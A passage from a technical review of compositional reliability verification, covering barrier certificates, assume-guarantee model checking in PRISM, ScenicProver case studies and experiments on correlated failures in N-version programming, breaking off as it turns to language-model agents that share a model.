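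Both figures are much too cautious for this building. The two models receive the same additive noise, so it cancels when one model's temperatures are subtracted from the other's. After each step, the difference in a room is at most 0.4 times its previous value, plus 0.1 times the previous difference in each neighbouring room, plus 0.005 for rounding. The largest difference in the building is therefore at most 0.6 times its previous value plus 0.005, and it never exceeds 0.0125 °C while the temperatures stay within the grid. This is true however the noise in different rooms is related.

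But the building can be unsafe even if its finite model is accurate. All 1,000 rooms have to stay between 19 and 21 °C, so they form a series system, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.21 °C per step. Suppose an ideal controller could bring every room to exactly 20 °C before each new disturbance. If the noise is normally distributed, a given room would then leave the comfort zone with probability 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ at each step. Over 100 steps, the probability that at least one room leaves it would be about 0.17 if the rooms' noise is independent, and about 0.0002 if they all receive the same noise. The union bound is 0.19 in both cases, which is close for independent noise but 1,000 times too high for shared noise.

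### A maximum that hides the number of subsystems

Lavaei and colleagues emphasise that their bound does not grow with the number of subsystems. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) distinguishes this "max-type" reasoning from an older "sum-type" version, in which the function for the whole system is a weighted sum of the local ones and the error grows with the size of the network.

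However, the step from the local functions to their maximum is not valid in general. It requires the average of the maximum to be no larger than the maximum of the averages, but it is always at least as large. The theorem relies on Jensen's inequality, which gives an upper bound on the average of a concave function, but the maximum is convex.

Suppose 1,000 subsystems do not influence one another, and each is unsafe with probability 0.0001 in each step. Let the local function be 1 if a subsystem is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Its average after one step is 0.0001 for every subsystem. If the average of the maximum over all subsystems were also 0.0001, the probability that any subsystem became unsafe within ten steps would be at most 0.001. But if the subsystems are independent, this probability is 0.63. The 0.001 bound holds only if the subsystems all become unsafe together, as they might through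 a shared cause, so the proof fails when they are independent.

Adding the averages instead is sound, because the maximum of several non-negative numbers is never larger than their sum. This holds for any dependence, but it makes ψ up to 1,000 times larger for 1,000 subsystems. The closeness of the room model does not depend on this correction, because its local inequality holds for every value of the noise, not only on average.

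### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety without dividing the state space into a grid. It is a function B of the system's state that is never negative, is at most γ wherever the system can start, and is at least λ wherever the system is unsafe. If B never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches λ is at most γ/λ. Similarly, a gambler who starts a fair game with 1 euro and cannot go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100 euros. A solver can search directly for a polynomial B that meets these conditions.

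Such a certificate covers all future time, but often none exists. For example, normal noise will eventually push a room's temperature out of any bounded range. The usual remedy is to let B rise on average by a small amount ψ when it is low, which gives a bound for a limited number of steps T:

1 − (1 − γ/λ) × (1 − ψ/λ)ᵀ

*Compositional Construction of Control Barrier Certificates for Large-Scale Stochastic Switched Systems* (Nejati, Soudjani and Zamani, 2020) applies this to another ring of 1,000 rooms. The rooms exchange less heat, with coefficients of 0.005 for each neighbour, 0.022 for the outside air at −1 °C, and, for the heater at 50 °C, 0.05 times one of seven settings from 0 to 0.6. The noise is 0.25 times a random variable. Every room starts between 19 and 21 °C and has to stay between 17 and 23 °C for ten steps. Each room has the same fourth-degree polynomial as its local function,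 with γ = 0.16, λ = 1.2 and ψ = 0.000707.

Nejati and colleagues take the largest of the 1,000 local values as the certificate for the building, and conclude that all the rooms stay within the range with probability at least 87% (their constants give 86%). Almost all of the 14% bound on the failure probability comes from the ratio γ/λ = 0.133, which would be the same for a single time step. The conclusion also depends on the invalid inference from averages to a maximum. On their own, the local certificates limit each room's failure probability to about 0.14, so the union bound over 1,000 rooms is 138, which is uninformative because it exceeds 1.

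A better local function gives a very strong bound for the same building. Suppose the noise is standard normal, and a thermostat turns each heater off above 20 °C and to its highest setting below. In each step, this moves a room at least 0.4 °C towards 20 °C on average (or past it, if it is already close), even if its neighbours are at the edge of the permitted range. The function e^(12|temperature − 20|) is at most e¹² at the start and at least e³⁶ in a room that has left the range. Each room adds about 10⁻¹⁰ to the bound over ten steps, including the function's possible average rise near 20 °C, so the probability that any of the 1,000 rooms leaves the range is at most about 10⁻⁷. Because the local functions are added, the bound holds however the rooms' noise is related. The original certificate was weak because of the choice of polynomial, and allowing for unknown dependence increases the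 bound by a factor of at most 1,000.

### What a sum of certificates proves

Anand, Lavaei and Zamani (2021), in *Compositional Synthesis of Control Barrier Certificates for Networks of Stochastic Systems*, also use a sum of local functions. Each local function may rise on average, but by no more than a quadratic expression in the signals that enter and leave its subsystem. A dissipativity condition, which is a matrix inequality on the connections, ensures that these expressions add up to zero or less across the network, so the total never rises on average. For some patterns of connection, the condition holds for any number of subsystems. Otherwise, the computation needed to check it grows with the cube of that number, although it can grow linearly in sparse networks.

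Averages can be added whatever the dependence between them, so this proof does not need the noise in different subsystems to be independent. What it proves depends on the definition of "unsafe". Each of the N local functions is at most ηᵢ at the start and at least 1 when its own subsystem is unsafe. Anand and colleagues use N as the threshold for the sum, which gives the bound

(η₁ + … + η_N)/N

However, the sum is only guaranteed to reach N if every subsystem is unsafe at the same time. If a single unsafe subsystem is a disaster, the threshold has to be 1 and the bound is η₁ + … + η_N. With 1,000 subsystems and ηᵢ = 10⁻⁶, the first bound is 10⁻⁶ and the second is 10⁻³. These match what one can prove from marginal probabilities alone for 1,000 identical components in a redundant system and a series system, respectively.

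Anand, Lavaei and Zamani also developed a max-type version for finite horizons. *From Small-Gain Theory to Compositional Construction of Barrier Certificates* (2021) explicitly assumes that the unsafe region is a product of local ones, so the system is unsafe only when every subsystem is in its own unsafe region. This assumption fits a set of redundant safeguards better than a building in which every room has to stay warm.

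### Multiplying certificates for redundant safeguards

A verifier could prove that two safeguards rarely fail together by multiplying their certificates. Suppose that B₁ and B₂ never rise on average and that, given the current state, the noise in the two safeguards is independent. The average of the product B₁B₂ after one step is then the product of the two averages, so B₁B₂ never rises on average either. The product is at most η₁η₂ at the start and at least 1 when both safeguards are unsafe, so the probability that both are ever unsafe at the same time is at most η₁η₂. With η₁ = η₂ = 0.001, this bound is one in a million.

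A shared disturbance invalidates this proof, because the average of the product then also includes the covariance of B₁ and B₂ at each step, which can make the average rise. Without a limit on that covariance, the verifier has only the 0.001 bound from a single certificate.

Recent work on finite models also assumes independence. In *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems*, Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026) explicitly state that the subsystems' transitions are conditionally independent given the current state and the inputs. Their method first compares each noisy subsystem with a noise-free version, then compares that version with a finite model. The comparison works in both directions, whereas most earlier methods prove only that the finite model covers the behaviour of the original. With a one-way comparison, failure to find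 a controller for the finite model does not show that the original has none.

The result bounds an average difference, which Markov's inequality converts into a bound on probability. If the average of the q-th power of the difference is at most ε^q, then the probability of a difference of r or more at any given step is at most (ε/r)^q. In tests on rings of 6 to 14 rooms, Saharsh and colleagues found that their method was much faster than treating the building as a whole once there were more than a few rooms, and that the whole-building method failed to converge beyond ten rooms.

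A gust of cold air that reaches all the rooms in the same step violates their independence assumption, unless the modeller includes the weather as an input or a separate subsystem. A cold spell that lasts for many steps violates an assumption that all of these methods make, that the noise in successive steps is independent. The weather must then be part of the state, and the verifier can multiply two safeguards' certificates only if the certificates hold in every kind of weather and the remaining noise is independent.

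## Tool experiments comparing verification in parts with verification of the whole

A sound compositional bound can still be far from the true probability. Researchers can measure the gap by running both the compositional and the whole-system analysis on a model small enough to check whole. Most such comparisons use finite automata, for which the whole-system analysis gives the exact worst-case probability.

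### Two network protocols in PRISM

Kwiatkowska and colleagues built their proof rules into PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker. In 2013 they tested the rules on two protocols and compared the results with PRISM's ordinary whole-system check. They used a PC with 8 GB of memory and stopped any run that reached six hours.

The first protocol lets two or three processes agree on a value by tossing shared coins in successive rounds. Each coin is a small protocol based on a random walk, and sometimes the processes see different results. Raising a parameter K makes this rarer but takes more steps. The quantity of interest is the probability, under the worst scheduler, that the processes have still not agreed after a given number of rounds.

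| Processes, rounds, K | States in the whole model | Time, whole | Time, in parts | Exact probability | Compositional bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 2 | 5,158 | 0.6 s | 0.9 s | 0.108333 | 0.108333 |
| 2, 5, 20 | 671,894 | 473 s | 5.9 s | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| 3, 3, 2 | 1,418,545 | 3,589 s | 24 s | 0.229092 | 0.229092 |
| 3, 4, 2 | 150,487,585 | 20,372 s | 200 s | 0.052483 | 0.052483 |
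| 3, 3, 20 | 39,827,233 | over 6 hours | 67 s | unknown | 0.024960 |
| 3, 4, 20 | 2,028,200,209 | out of memory | 243 s | unknown | 0.000623 |

PRISM could compute both numbers for eight models, and the two agreed to every printed digit. For four of the six models with three processes, the whole-system check ran out of time or memory, while the compositional analysis never took more than about four minutes. In an earlier version of the experiment, on a slower computer, Kwiatkowska and colleagues needed 22 hours to check the 150-million-state model as a whole and about six minutes to check it in parts.

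The bounds are exact because the model makes the coins independent. With two processes and K = 20, the probability of no agreement is 0.0125 after three rounds, 0.0125² after four and 0.0125³ after five. Each further round acts as a redundant safeguard by giving the processes another chance to agree. The compositional analysis computes each coin's failure probability separately and multiplies the results. The product rule is valid here because the coins share no labels and their probabilities rest on no assumptions. From the marginal probabilities alone, the best upper bound would stay at 0.0125 however many rounds there were, which after five rounds is 6,400 times the actual probability.

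Kwiatkowska and colleagues also bounded the expected number of steps by adding up averages. The bounds were between 0% and 23% too high.

The second protocol, Zeroconf, gives a new device an address on a local network. The device picks an address at random and sends probes to ask whether another device already uses it. It takes an occupied address only if no probe gets an answer in time, so the probes are also redundant.

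| Probes | States in the whole model | Time, whole | Time, in parts | Exact probability of a wrong address | Compositional bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91,041 | 7.1 s | 3.1 s | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 16 |
| 4 | 313,541 | 21 s | 6.4 s | 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 420 |
| 6 | 811,290 | 59 s | 16 s | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 9,600 |
| 8 | 1,892,952 | 142 s | 32 s | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9,500 |

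Every two extra probes make a wrong address about 27 times less likely, but going from two probes to six hardly changes the compositional bound. If the device had to avoid a wrong address with probability 1 − 10⁻⁶, the whole-system check would verify the design with four probes in 21 seconds, while the compositional analysis would not verify it even with eight. The bound probably improves so little because the assumption about the network limits only the total probability of some pattern of messages, so the scheduler in the circular rule's last premise can concentrate the permitted failures in the runs where they do the most harm.

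Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe their bounds as generally quite precise. That is fair for the consensus protocol and for the probability that a Zeroconf device is not configured by a deadline, although the bounds on that probability were about four times too high. (One of the four exact probabilities printed for the deadline property is 3.3, which must be a misprint.) For this property, the compositional analysis was also slower than checking the whole system, by up to about 50%. Solving the linear programs took most of the time and limited the size of the models.

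The two protocols show that redundancy does not always make a compositional bound loose. For the coins, the researchers could use a rule that exploits independence. The Zeroconf device and network exchange messages, so the researchers had to use a different rule, and the bound lost most of the benefit of the extra probes. They wrote every assumption by hand, using their knowledge of the models, and an assumption they did not think of might have given a better Zeroconf bound.

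### Learning the assumptions

In *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning* (2010), Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker automated this step for the asymmetric rule. They adapted L*, an algorithm that learns a finite automaton by querying a teacher on whether particular sequences of labels should be allowed and whether a proposed automaton is correct. A model checker acts as the teacher.

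The paper illustrates the method with the sensor that skips 20% of its warnings and the device that fails in 10% of unwarned shutdowns. The goal is to prove that the system works with probability at least 0.98. The learner first submits short sequences to the model checker, which runs each one against the device alone. A warning on its own is harmless, but a shutdown order without a warning makes the device fail with probability 0.1, which is above the permitted 0.02. From these results, the learner forms the candidate assumption that no shutdown order ever arrives.

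The model checker calculates that this assumption would have to hold with probability at least 0.8. But the sensor always orders a shutdown eventually, so the assumption holds with probability 0. The checker's counterexample is a warning followed by a shutdown order. This sequence causes no failure, so the assumption was stricter than necessary. The learner's second assumption is that no shutdown order comes before a warning. The sensor satisfies this with probability 0.8, which completes the proof.

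In 14 test cases, the learned assumptions had between 2 and 14 states, while the components they replaced had between 16 and 113,569. PRISM could also check 13 of these systems whole, and the compositional lower bound on the probability of success matched the exact value in all 13.

However, Feng and colleagues selected case studies that suited the asymmetric rule, so this success rate does not apply to systems in general. The system failures in these case studies were also common, with exact probabilities between about 1% and 41%. The Zeroconf bounds were thousands of times too high for failure probabilities of 10⁻⁸ and below, and no test of the learning method involved failures nearly that rare.

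Users could not always have known that the lower bounds were tight. The tool also computes an upper bound on the probability of success by following one bad scheduler through the whole system. For a network of sensors, the two bounds coincided, so both were exact. For the consensus protocol with two processes, three rounds and K = 2, the bounds showed only that the probability of success lay between 0.891667 and 1. A check of the whole system was needed to establish that the true value is 0.891667.

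Learning assumptions also takes time. *Automated Learning of Probabilistic Assumptions for Compositional Reasoning*, a second paper by Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker, reported 15 comparisons, and the whole-system check was faster in 13 of them. In the most extreme case, a client-server system took 485 seconds to check with learning and 0.08 seconds without. The researchers point out that their tool was a prototype, while PRISM was highly optimised. In one of the two cases where learning was faster, it took about seven minutes, while the whole-system check had not finished after 24 hours.

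The second paper also includes a larger example based on flight software for NASA's Mars rovers. A program called an arbiter decides which of a rover's applications may use shared resources, such as the drive motors and antennas. The arbiter's message withdrawing a permission may get lost, and the rover might then drive and communicate at the same time. Feng and colleagues bounded the probability of this conflict over a fixed number of cycles.

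Treating all the applications as one component did not work once there were three of them and five resources, because the learning tool ran out of memory. The researchers then made each application a separate component and learned an assumption for each in turn:

| Applications, with 5 resources | States of the arbiter and property monitor | Time, whole | Time, in parts | Largest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
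| 3 | 224,974 | 48 s | 30 s | 4 states |
| 4 | 7,949,992 | out of memory | 123 s | 4 states |
| 5 | 265,559,722 | out of memory | 3,903 s | 4 states |

Four-state assumptions were enough in all these cases, but the arbiter grew about 34-fold with each additional application. Splitting off the applications does not shrink the arbiter, because it has to keep track of all of them. The real software has 11 applications and 15 resources, so this decomposition would soon have become infeasible too.

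Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke (2012), in *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems*, generate assumptions in a different way. They start with a copy of one component in which many states are merged, and check it together with the other component. If the check fails, the tool produces a counterexample and tests whether the real component could behave that way. If it couldn't, the tool splits some of the merged states and tries again. The number of rounds cannot exceed the number of states in the component, so the process always ends.

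Komuravelli and colleagues prove that a counterexample here may have to be a tree that branches wherever the component makes a random choice, rather than a single sequence of events. They report that the assumptions stayed small in their examples and saved time and memory. But their method checks whether one automaton simulates another, so it gives a yes-or-no answer and no probability bound to compare with an exact value.

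### Components that run one after another

So far, the components have run at the same time, which is why their numbers of states multiply. If only one component is active at a time, the numbers add up instead, as when a robot crosses a building room by room and each room has its own model. In *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs*, Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues (2023) describe such systems with diagrams in which the exits of one component lead to the entrances of others. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is nearly the same as a probabilistic automaton.) Their algorithm computes the best expected reward for the whole system from results for the components, and they report performance advantages in their experiments.

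Unknown dependence does not make these methods less exact. Events in earlier rooms can affect the next room only through the entrance the robot uses, so a verifier who keeps the right information about each component can compute the exact answer for the whole system.

That information has to include trade-offs between exits. Suppose one strategy leads the robot to the left exit with probability 0.9 and to the right exit with probability 0.1, while another gives 0.2 and 0.8. The largest probabilities for the two exits are 0.9 and 0.8, but no strategy achieves both. A verifier who kept only these two numbers would get a loose bound. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (2024) uses the curve of achievable combinations instead.

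Such curves can become very complicated. According to *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), the computation required to find them can grow faster than any polynomial even if every component has only a few exits. The paper itself addresses the easier question of whether the system can be controlled so that, with probability 1, it keeps returning to some desired state forever. Answering this requires knowing which exits a strategy might reach and whether it might visit a desired state inside the component, but not how probable these outcomes are. A simple algorithm that lists all possible combinations takes exponential time in the number of exits, but van der Vegt and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm.

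Sequential composition does not help when two safeguards operate at the same time. A modeller would have to put both into one component, and their numbers of states would multiply again.

### Combining tests, proofs and specifications in ScenicProver

All these methods need a list of each component's states, which nobody has for a camera with a neural network. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for systems that contain such black boxes. The user describes the system's surroundings in Scenic, a programming language for random scenarios such as traffic scenes, and a simulator generates runs of the system in them.

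A contract in ScenicProver consists of an assumption and a guarantee, both written in a logic that can describe how quantities change over a run. A run satisfies the contract if the assumption is false or the guarantee is true. The tool looks for a lower bound on the probability that a random run satisfies the contract, and it accepts three sources of evidence:

- Testing: the tool simulates a fixed number of independent runs, counts how many satisfy the contract, and computes an exact confidence bound.
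- Proof: if the proof checker Lean accepts a proof of the contract, the probability is 1.
- Assumption: the user enters a probability and a confidence level, for example from a manufacturer's specification.

If two components satisfy their contracts with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, ScenicProver gives p₁ + p₂ − 1 as a lower bound on the probability that both contracts hold. This is the union bound again, so it holds however the failures depend on each other.

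The tool does assume that the evidence for the two bounds is independent, though not that the failures are. If p₁ is a correct bound with confidence c₁ and p₂ with confidence c₂, the tool assigns the combined bound a confidence of c₁c₂. This would be unjustified if, for example, both bounds came from the same simulations, but the error is negligible at high confidence levels. Two confidence levels of 99.9% give 99.8001% by multiplication and 99.8% by the union bound, which doesn't require independence.

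Vin and colleagues also introduce an operation called weak merge, which divides the possible conditions into two groups. Suppose the first contract's assumption A holds with probability a. If the first contract has a bound of p₁ when A holds, and the second has a bound of p₂ when it doesn't, the merged contract has the bound

a × p₁ + (1 − a) × p₂

The merged contract requires at least one of the two guarantees to hold. In both of the paper's case studies, the two guarantees are the same, so the merged contract requires that guarantee in all conditions. The resulting bound is better than p₁ + p₂ − 1 because the two groups of conditions never occur together.

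The operation is most useful if the first contract has a proof. ScenicProver then draws random scenes and counts each one in which A holds as a success, without simulating it. This saves time only if the starting conditions already determine whether A holds, as they do when A concerns the weather or the width of the car ahead.

### The braking study

The first case study is an automatic emergency braking system with a radar, a laser sensor and a camera, whose distance readings go through a median filter. Vin and colleagues assume that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow. If both are accurate, the median is accurate whatever the camera reports. They proved this in Lean. The proof covers 35% of the scenes, so they could spend all eight hours of simulation on the other 65%.

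| | Testing in all conditions | With proofs and sensor specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Perception system | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Brakes (assumed) | 99% | 99% |
| Car keeps its distance | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The bounds in the last row have a confidence of 99.8%. The second analysis got a better result in 15 minutes than the first did in eight hours. The paper describes the first analysis as testing the system as a monolith, but its bound is also compositional, because it comes from testing only the perception system in simulation and then subtracting the assumed 1% for the brakes. So the study does not compare a compositional bound with a direct test of whether the car keeps its distance.

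The uncertified probability fell by about a third, from 8.45% to 5.41%, and roughly the same share of scenes no longer needed testing. If the system were allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁶, 5.41% would still be 54,000 times the limit. Even perfect sensors would leave the 1% assumed for the brakes, which is 10,000 times the limit.

The simulation counts in the paper's appendix also cast doubt on the assumed sensor specifications. The perception system was inaccurate in 220 of 3,594 valid runs (6.1%) across all conditions, and in 197 of 3,643 (5.4%) when only the difficult conditions were tested. If it were always accurate in the good conditions, the rate across all conditions should have been about 3.5%. The difference between 3.5% and the observed 6.1% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

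The direct tests support an accuracy of at most about 95.2%, so the certified minimum of 95.59% looks too high. The simulated sensors may sometimes violate their specifications in good conditions, or the two sets of runs may have differed in some other way. The car might still keep its distance in 94.59% of runs, since not every wrong reading is dangerous, but the argument for that number depends on the 95.59% minimum.

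### The drone study

The second case study is a drone that flies along a wall in the wind. It must stay at least a metre from the wall and the floor, and move closer whenever it is too far away. It estimates its position by satellite and by a camera-based system, and a filter combines the two. The researchers assumed that both sensors and the drone's response to commands meet their specifications when satellite reception is good and the wind is light enough. From this they proved that the drone behaves correctly in those conditions, which cover 53% of the scenes.

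This experiment does compare the tool with a test of the whole system. In eight hours, the researchers simulated 1,752 flights across all conditions without a failure, which gives a lower bound of 99.61% on the probability of success, at 99.9% confidence. With the proofs, they simulated 1,738 flights in the 47% of conditions that the proofs didn't cover, also without a failure. The tool counted another 1,980 scenes as successes without simulating them, which raised the bound to 99.81%.

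The number of simulated flights hardly changed, and each flight still involved the whole drone. The bound improved only because proofs and assumed specifications replaced the tests on 53% of the scenes. On the other 47%, the tests alone give a bound of 99.60%, so the weak merge formula gives 0.53 × 1 + 0.47 × 0.996, or about 99.81%.

This halved the uncertified part from 0.39% to 0.19%, which is still 1,900 times the threshold of 10⁻⁶. To reach that threshold with the same 0.4% limit from testing, the proofs would have to cover about 99.975% of the scenes instead of 53%. The specifications would also have to be that reliable. Vin and colleagues treat them as certain, but if one failed in one flight in 10,000, the proof could no longer support a bound of 10⁻⁶.

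Covering more conditions by proof may be getting easier. The researchers spent significant time writing the braking proofs by hand, but Claude Code, an AI coding agent, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. They judged the two studies similarly complex. ScenicProver generates each theorem from the contracts and Lean checks the proof, so a mistake by the agent cannot make a false theorem pass.

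Lean cannot check whether the specifications and the simulator match reality. The drone model includes one important shared cause, since strong wind disturbs both the camera-based position estimate and the drone's movements. The braking model treats the sensors' weaknesses as separate. The laser fails in rain and snow, the radar fails on narrow cars, and the camera has the same small random error in all weather. If rain disturbed both the laser and the camera, two of the three readings would be unreliable at once, and the median could then be wrong even with a perfect radar. Testing in this simulator would not reveal that, because rain does not affect the simulated camera. The designer would need evidence about how often real sensors fail together.

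## Experiments on whether separately built components fail independently

Evidence about joint failures is easier to collect for software than for sensors, because researchers can run many versions of a program on millions of inputs. They began doing so in the 1980s to test N-version programming, a technique in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and a voter takes the majority answer. Advocates expected a large gain in reliability because they multiplied the versions' failure probabilities, which is correct only if the versions fail independently.

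### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and each got a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

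The 27 programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.0007 per input. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about 100 standard deviations above the roughly 126 expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

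The published counts also show where the truth lay between independence and the worst case. For two programs picked at random from the 27, the averages are:

| | Inputs per million on which both fail |
|---|---|
| Product of the two failure rates | 0.36 |
| Observed | 13 |
| Most that the two failure rates allow | 119 |

Multiplying two programs' failure rates gives a joint failure rate 36 times too low, and the Fréchet limit is nine times too high. These are averages, and individual pairs can be far from them. Program 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 inputs that made program 8, from Virginia, fail, so this pair reached the Fréchet limit. Many other pairs never failed on the same input.

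Redundancy still helped a great deal. A vote among three of the programs failed on about 40 inputs per million on average, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one per million.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The researchers had already corrected the specification after an earlier experiment, so it was not the cause of the shared faults. In the preliminary analysis, all of these faults involved students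 from both universities, so they did not come from one university's teaching.

### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, an advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They argued that the programmers in the experiment were students who had written small programs as a class exercise, without a strict development method or enough testing. They also pointed to their own experiment with six programs in six languages, which had found very few identical faults.

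Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also noted that the six-language study had counted identical faults, not coincident failures. A voter's reliability depends on whether the programs fail on the same input, and quite different faults can cause that. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, so its programmers had less freedom to produce different designs.

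A replication organised by NASA supports them. Students at four universities wrote 20 programs, the researchers ran these on 921,000 inputs, and the failures were again dependent. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) published the study as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, and John Kelly, one of the critics, was a co-author.

Knight and Leveson counted a system failure whenever a majority of its programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. One objection is that a voter would detect the disagreement. This objection is stronger for systems that can stop safely. In a Swedish railway control system that uses two programs, a disagreement turns the signals red, so two different wrong answers delay the trains but do not cause a collision. Knight and Leveson's definition is right for a system that has to keep operating, because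 it cannot respond to a disagreement by stopping.

### Difficult inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, use a simple model to explain why programmers who never talk to each other can write programs that fail on the same inputs. They imagine picking a program at random from all those that programmers might write for a given specification. Let θ(x), the difficulty of input x, be the probability that such a program fails on x. The average of θ(x) over the inputs that occur in use is p, the probability that a random program fails on a random input.

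Now pick two programs separately. On a fixed input x, they fail independently of each other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². For a random input, we have to average this square. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if practically all inputs are equally difficult. Otherwise, two separately written programs fail together more often than the product of their failure probabilities would imply. If one program fails, the input is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

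This is the same reasoning as in the example of two safeguards in bad weather, with the input in place of the weather, and it relies on the same assumption of conditional independence. Eckhardt and Lee assume that the programmers' mistakes have no connection once the input is fixed, which favors N-version programming.

In the 27-program experiment, p² is about 0.5 per million, and two programs failed together on 13 inputs per million. (The table's 0.36 is slightly lower because it uses each program's own failure rate.) If the programs are a random sample, the variance of difficulty therefore accounts for about 96% of the joint failures.

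*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which no program ever fails on 99% of inputs. On the other 1%, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails ranges from 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the input. Across all inputs, a random program fails with probability 0.0058, and two random programs both fail with probability 0.0037. If the programs failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.0058², or 0.000034, which is about 110 times smaller.

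A majority vote does even worse in this example. The formula for a vote of three programs gives a failure probability of 0.0063, higher than for one program alone. Most of the failures come from inputs on which a program is more likely to fail than not, and on those inputs the majority is usually wrong.

### Different methods for different programs

A project manager can try to make the programs differ by prescribing a different language or testing method for each team. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to this case in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Each method A and B now has its own difficulty function, and the result is

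P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose 1% of inputs involve very large numbers and another 1% involve very small ones. Suppose also that programs from method A fail only on half of the large-number inputs, and programs from method B fail only on half of the small-number inputs. Each program then fails with probability 0.005, but a program from A never fails on the same input as a program from B.

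Negative covariance offers little benefit when failures are rare, since it lowers the joint probability only from 0.000025 to zero. The evidence for it is also thin. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one from an experiment in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived. Estimating the covariance requires many programs from each method, which no real project has.

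Using different methods usually helps even without negative covariance. If methods A and B are equally reliable on average, a pair with one program from each is expected to do at least as well as the average of a pair from A and a pair from B. But if B produces much worse programs than A, two programs from A may be safer than one of each, even though their failures overlap more.

These formulas give averages over all the programs teams might have written, but a certificate has to cover the two programs they actually wrote. An engineer who had installed programs 8 and 20 would have needed the joint failure rate of that pair, and could not have relied on the average of 13 per million.

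### Why testing cannot confirm independence

Knight and Leveson could refute independence with a million inputs because their programs failed fairly often. The same experiment is impossible for very reliable components. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes this argument. It was written at NASA, where engineers had to consider failure probabilities of around 10⁻⁹ per flight.

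A tester needs about 3/q independent trials without a failure to support a failure probability below q at 95% confidence. Suppose two programs each fail with probability 0.00003. If they fail independently, their joint failure probability is about 10⁻⁹. Supporting the figure for each program takes about 100,000 trials, but supporting the joint figure directly takes about 3 × 10⁹, or 95 years at one trial per second. An engineer who assumes independence can skip these joint trials, but would need to run them all to show that joint failures are as rare as the assumption implies.

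Shorter tests can make programs seem independent when they aren't. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and coincident failures occur once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have about a 92% chance of showing no coincident failures. An engineer who concluded from such a test that the programs fail independently would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for a vote of three, but the true rate would be more than 300 times higher.

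Extrapolating from dependence measured in less reliable programs would give an estimate that nobody could check, and there are reasons to expect dependence to change as programs improve. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch the faults peculiar to one program more easily than those that many programmers share. Their reply cites a later study with eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. Better testing could then lower each program's failure rate while making the remaining failures more dependent.

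Direct testing is feasible for more modest targets. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 46,000 failure-free demands support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence, and mention that the software protecting Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor underwent such a test. The test covers any joint failures in the software, so it doesn't require assuming independence.

### Language-model agents that share a model

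For decades, the cost of writing a program several times discouraged N-version programming outside safety-critical systems. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs cheap to write, which has revived interest in producing many versions from one specification. Developers also have language models check one another's work. Both uses raise the question of whether two models, or two copies of one model, make the same mistakes.

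Varun Pratap Bhardwaj of the company Qualixar and two independent researchers in India tested this in August 2026 with 18,000 two-agent missions. The test was part of the work that produced their certificate from measured joint outcomes. In each mission, one agent did a retail or finance task, such as calculating an order or applying a refund policy, then handed over to a second agent. Ordinary code, not another language model, checked whether each agent had met its contract.

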